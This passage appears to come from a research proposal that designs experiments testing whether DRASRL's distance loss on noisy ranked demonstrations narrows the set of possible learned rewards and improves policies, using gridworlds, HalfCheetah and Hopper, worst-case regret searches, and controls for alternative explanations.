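Two small grids are the best place to start, because an algorithm can compute the exact best policy for any reward on them. In the first grid, each mistake wastes one step, so DRASRL's premise is roughly right. In the second, a mistake ends the episode, as in the corridor, so the premise is badly wrong. Both grids need a suboptimal demonstrator and a trade-off that the ranking does not determine, such as how much worse mud is than sand. Otherwise, the distances would add nothing useful. HalfCheetah and Hopper come next, to allow comparison with earlier results.

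To search for remaining ambiguity, we use a pool of varied policies, including ones that stand still, quit early, move at random or copy the demonstrator. For each pair of policies, we train one reward network to score the first as far above the second as possible, and another to do the reverse. Both networks must keep the ranking loss, and any added loss, within 1% of the value reached in normal training. If both networks succeed, the losses do not determine which policy is better.

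We then optimise a policy for each of these extreme rewards and measure its true regret. The largest regret found is a lower bound on the worst possible regret, because the search may miss a reward that leads to higher regret. All conditions therefore need equal search effort.

The search should run twice, once with unlimited weights in the reward head and once with weights no larger than normal training produces. If the earlier argument about a tiny extra feature is right, DRASRL's loss will not exclude any reward functions in the unlimited search. If the worst regret falls only when the weights are limited, the distance loss needs weight decay or short training to reduce it.

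A separate check tests whether each condition still allows the true reward. We fix the network's output to the true reward, then choose its scale and adjust the features to minimize the losses. If the losses stay well above normal, that condition has ruled out the true reward. We expect distances on returns to fail this check on the second grid.

We take the normal reward from each condition and the two extreme rewards that disagree most. We train three policies on each reward in the original environment. We then change the environment, for example by blocking a route or making the robot heavier, and train the policies again from scratch with the reward frozen. We record the true return throughout training and compare the trained policy's return under the learned reward with that of the best known policy, as Tien and colleagues did.

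The procedure should use at least ten independently generated sets of noisy trajectories, since Chen and colleagues found that results depend heavily on them. That makes 5 × 10 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 900 policies per task, which would take much longer to train for a robot than on a grid. Each set of trajectories counts as one observation, however many policies come from it. With ten sets, the average gain must be about 0.7 standard deviations to be significant in a paired t-test at the 5% level. With three sets, it would have to be about 2.5.

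### What the results would mean

DRASRL's claim would gain strong support if its distance loss lowered the worst regret, kept the true reward among the candidates and raised the true return, while the shuffled and unrelated losses did none of these. The worst regret would also have to fall with unlimited head weights to show that the loss itself caused the drop.

A further test separates the effect of narrowing from the loss's other effects. We train many reward networks on the ranking alone and pick out those whose rewards happen to satisfy the distances. If narrowing causes the improvement, policies trained on these rewards should do about as well as policies trained on rewards learned with the distance loss. If they do no better than other ranking-only policies, the benefit comes from something else.

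| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Worst regret falls, but true returns don't rise | The loss narrows the set without improving the policy |
| True returns rise, but worst regret stays the same | Training selects a better reward from the same set |
| Shuffled distances help as much as real ones | The information in the distances is irrelevant |
| The unrelated loss helps as much | Extra training of the features helps in general |
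| Distances help on the first grid and hurt on the second | The benefit depends on the premise about noise |
| Returns rise only in the original environment | The reward is no better for use elsewhere |

The first, third and fourth results would each refute the causal claim for the task tested. The second would refute DRASRL's explanation, but the method would still be useful to someone who only wants a good policy.

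Three other explanations for the improvement need their own tests. One is that the distance loss may produce a smoother reward. To test this, we average the ranking-only reward over neighbouring steps and train again. If the new policy performs as well as the one trained on the distance-loss reward, smoothness is enough to explain the improvement, provided that averaging hasn't changed which policy is best. We can check that exactly on the grids.

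It is simpler to test whether better scaling explains the gains. We repeat the policy training without dividing the rewards by their standard deviation. If the distance loss has an advantage only in that case, it was mainly setting a convenient scale. Because the division doesn't equalise reward variance under the untrained policy, we also record that variance and check whether it predicts the gains.

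If the distance loss only makes optimisation easier, ranking-only policies should catch up when they train for longer. The exact solver should also find equally good policies for both rewards on the grids. We would most expect this result on HalfCheetah, because Tien and colleagues traced a failure there to the optimiser.

We predict that distances on returns will help on the first grid and hurt on the second. We expect DRASRL's loss on features to improve the HalfCheetah policy again without lowering the worst regret in the unlimited search. We are much less sure about the shuffled distances, which are the easiest condition to add to the existing experiments because they only require relabelling the noise levels.
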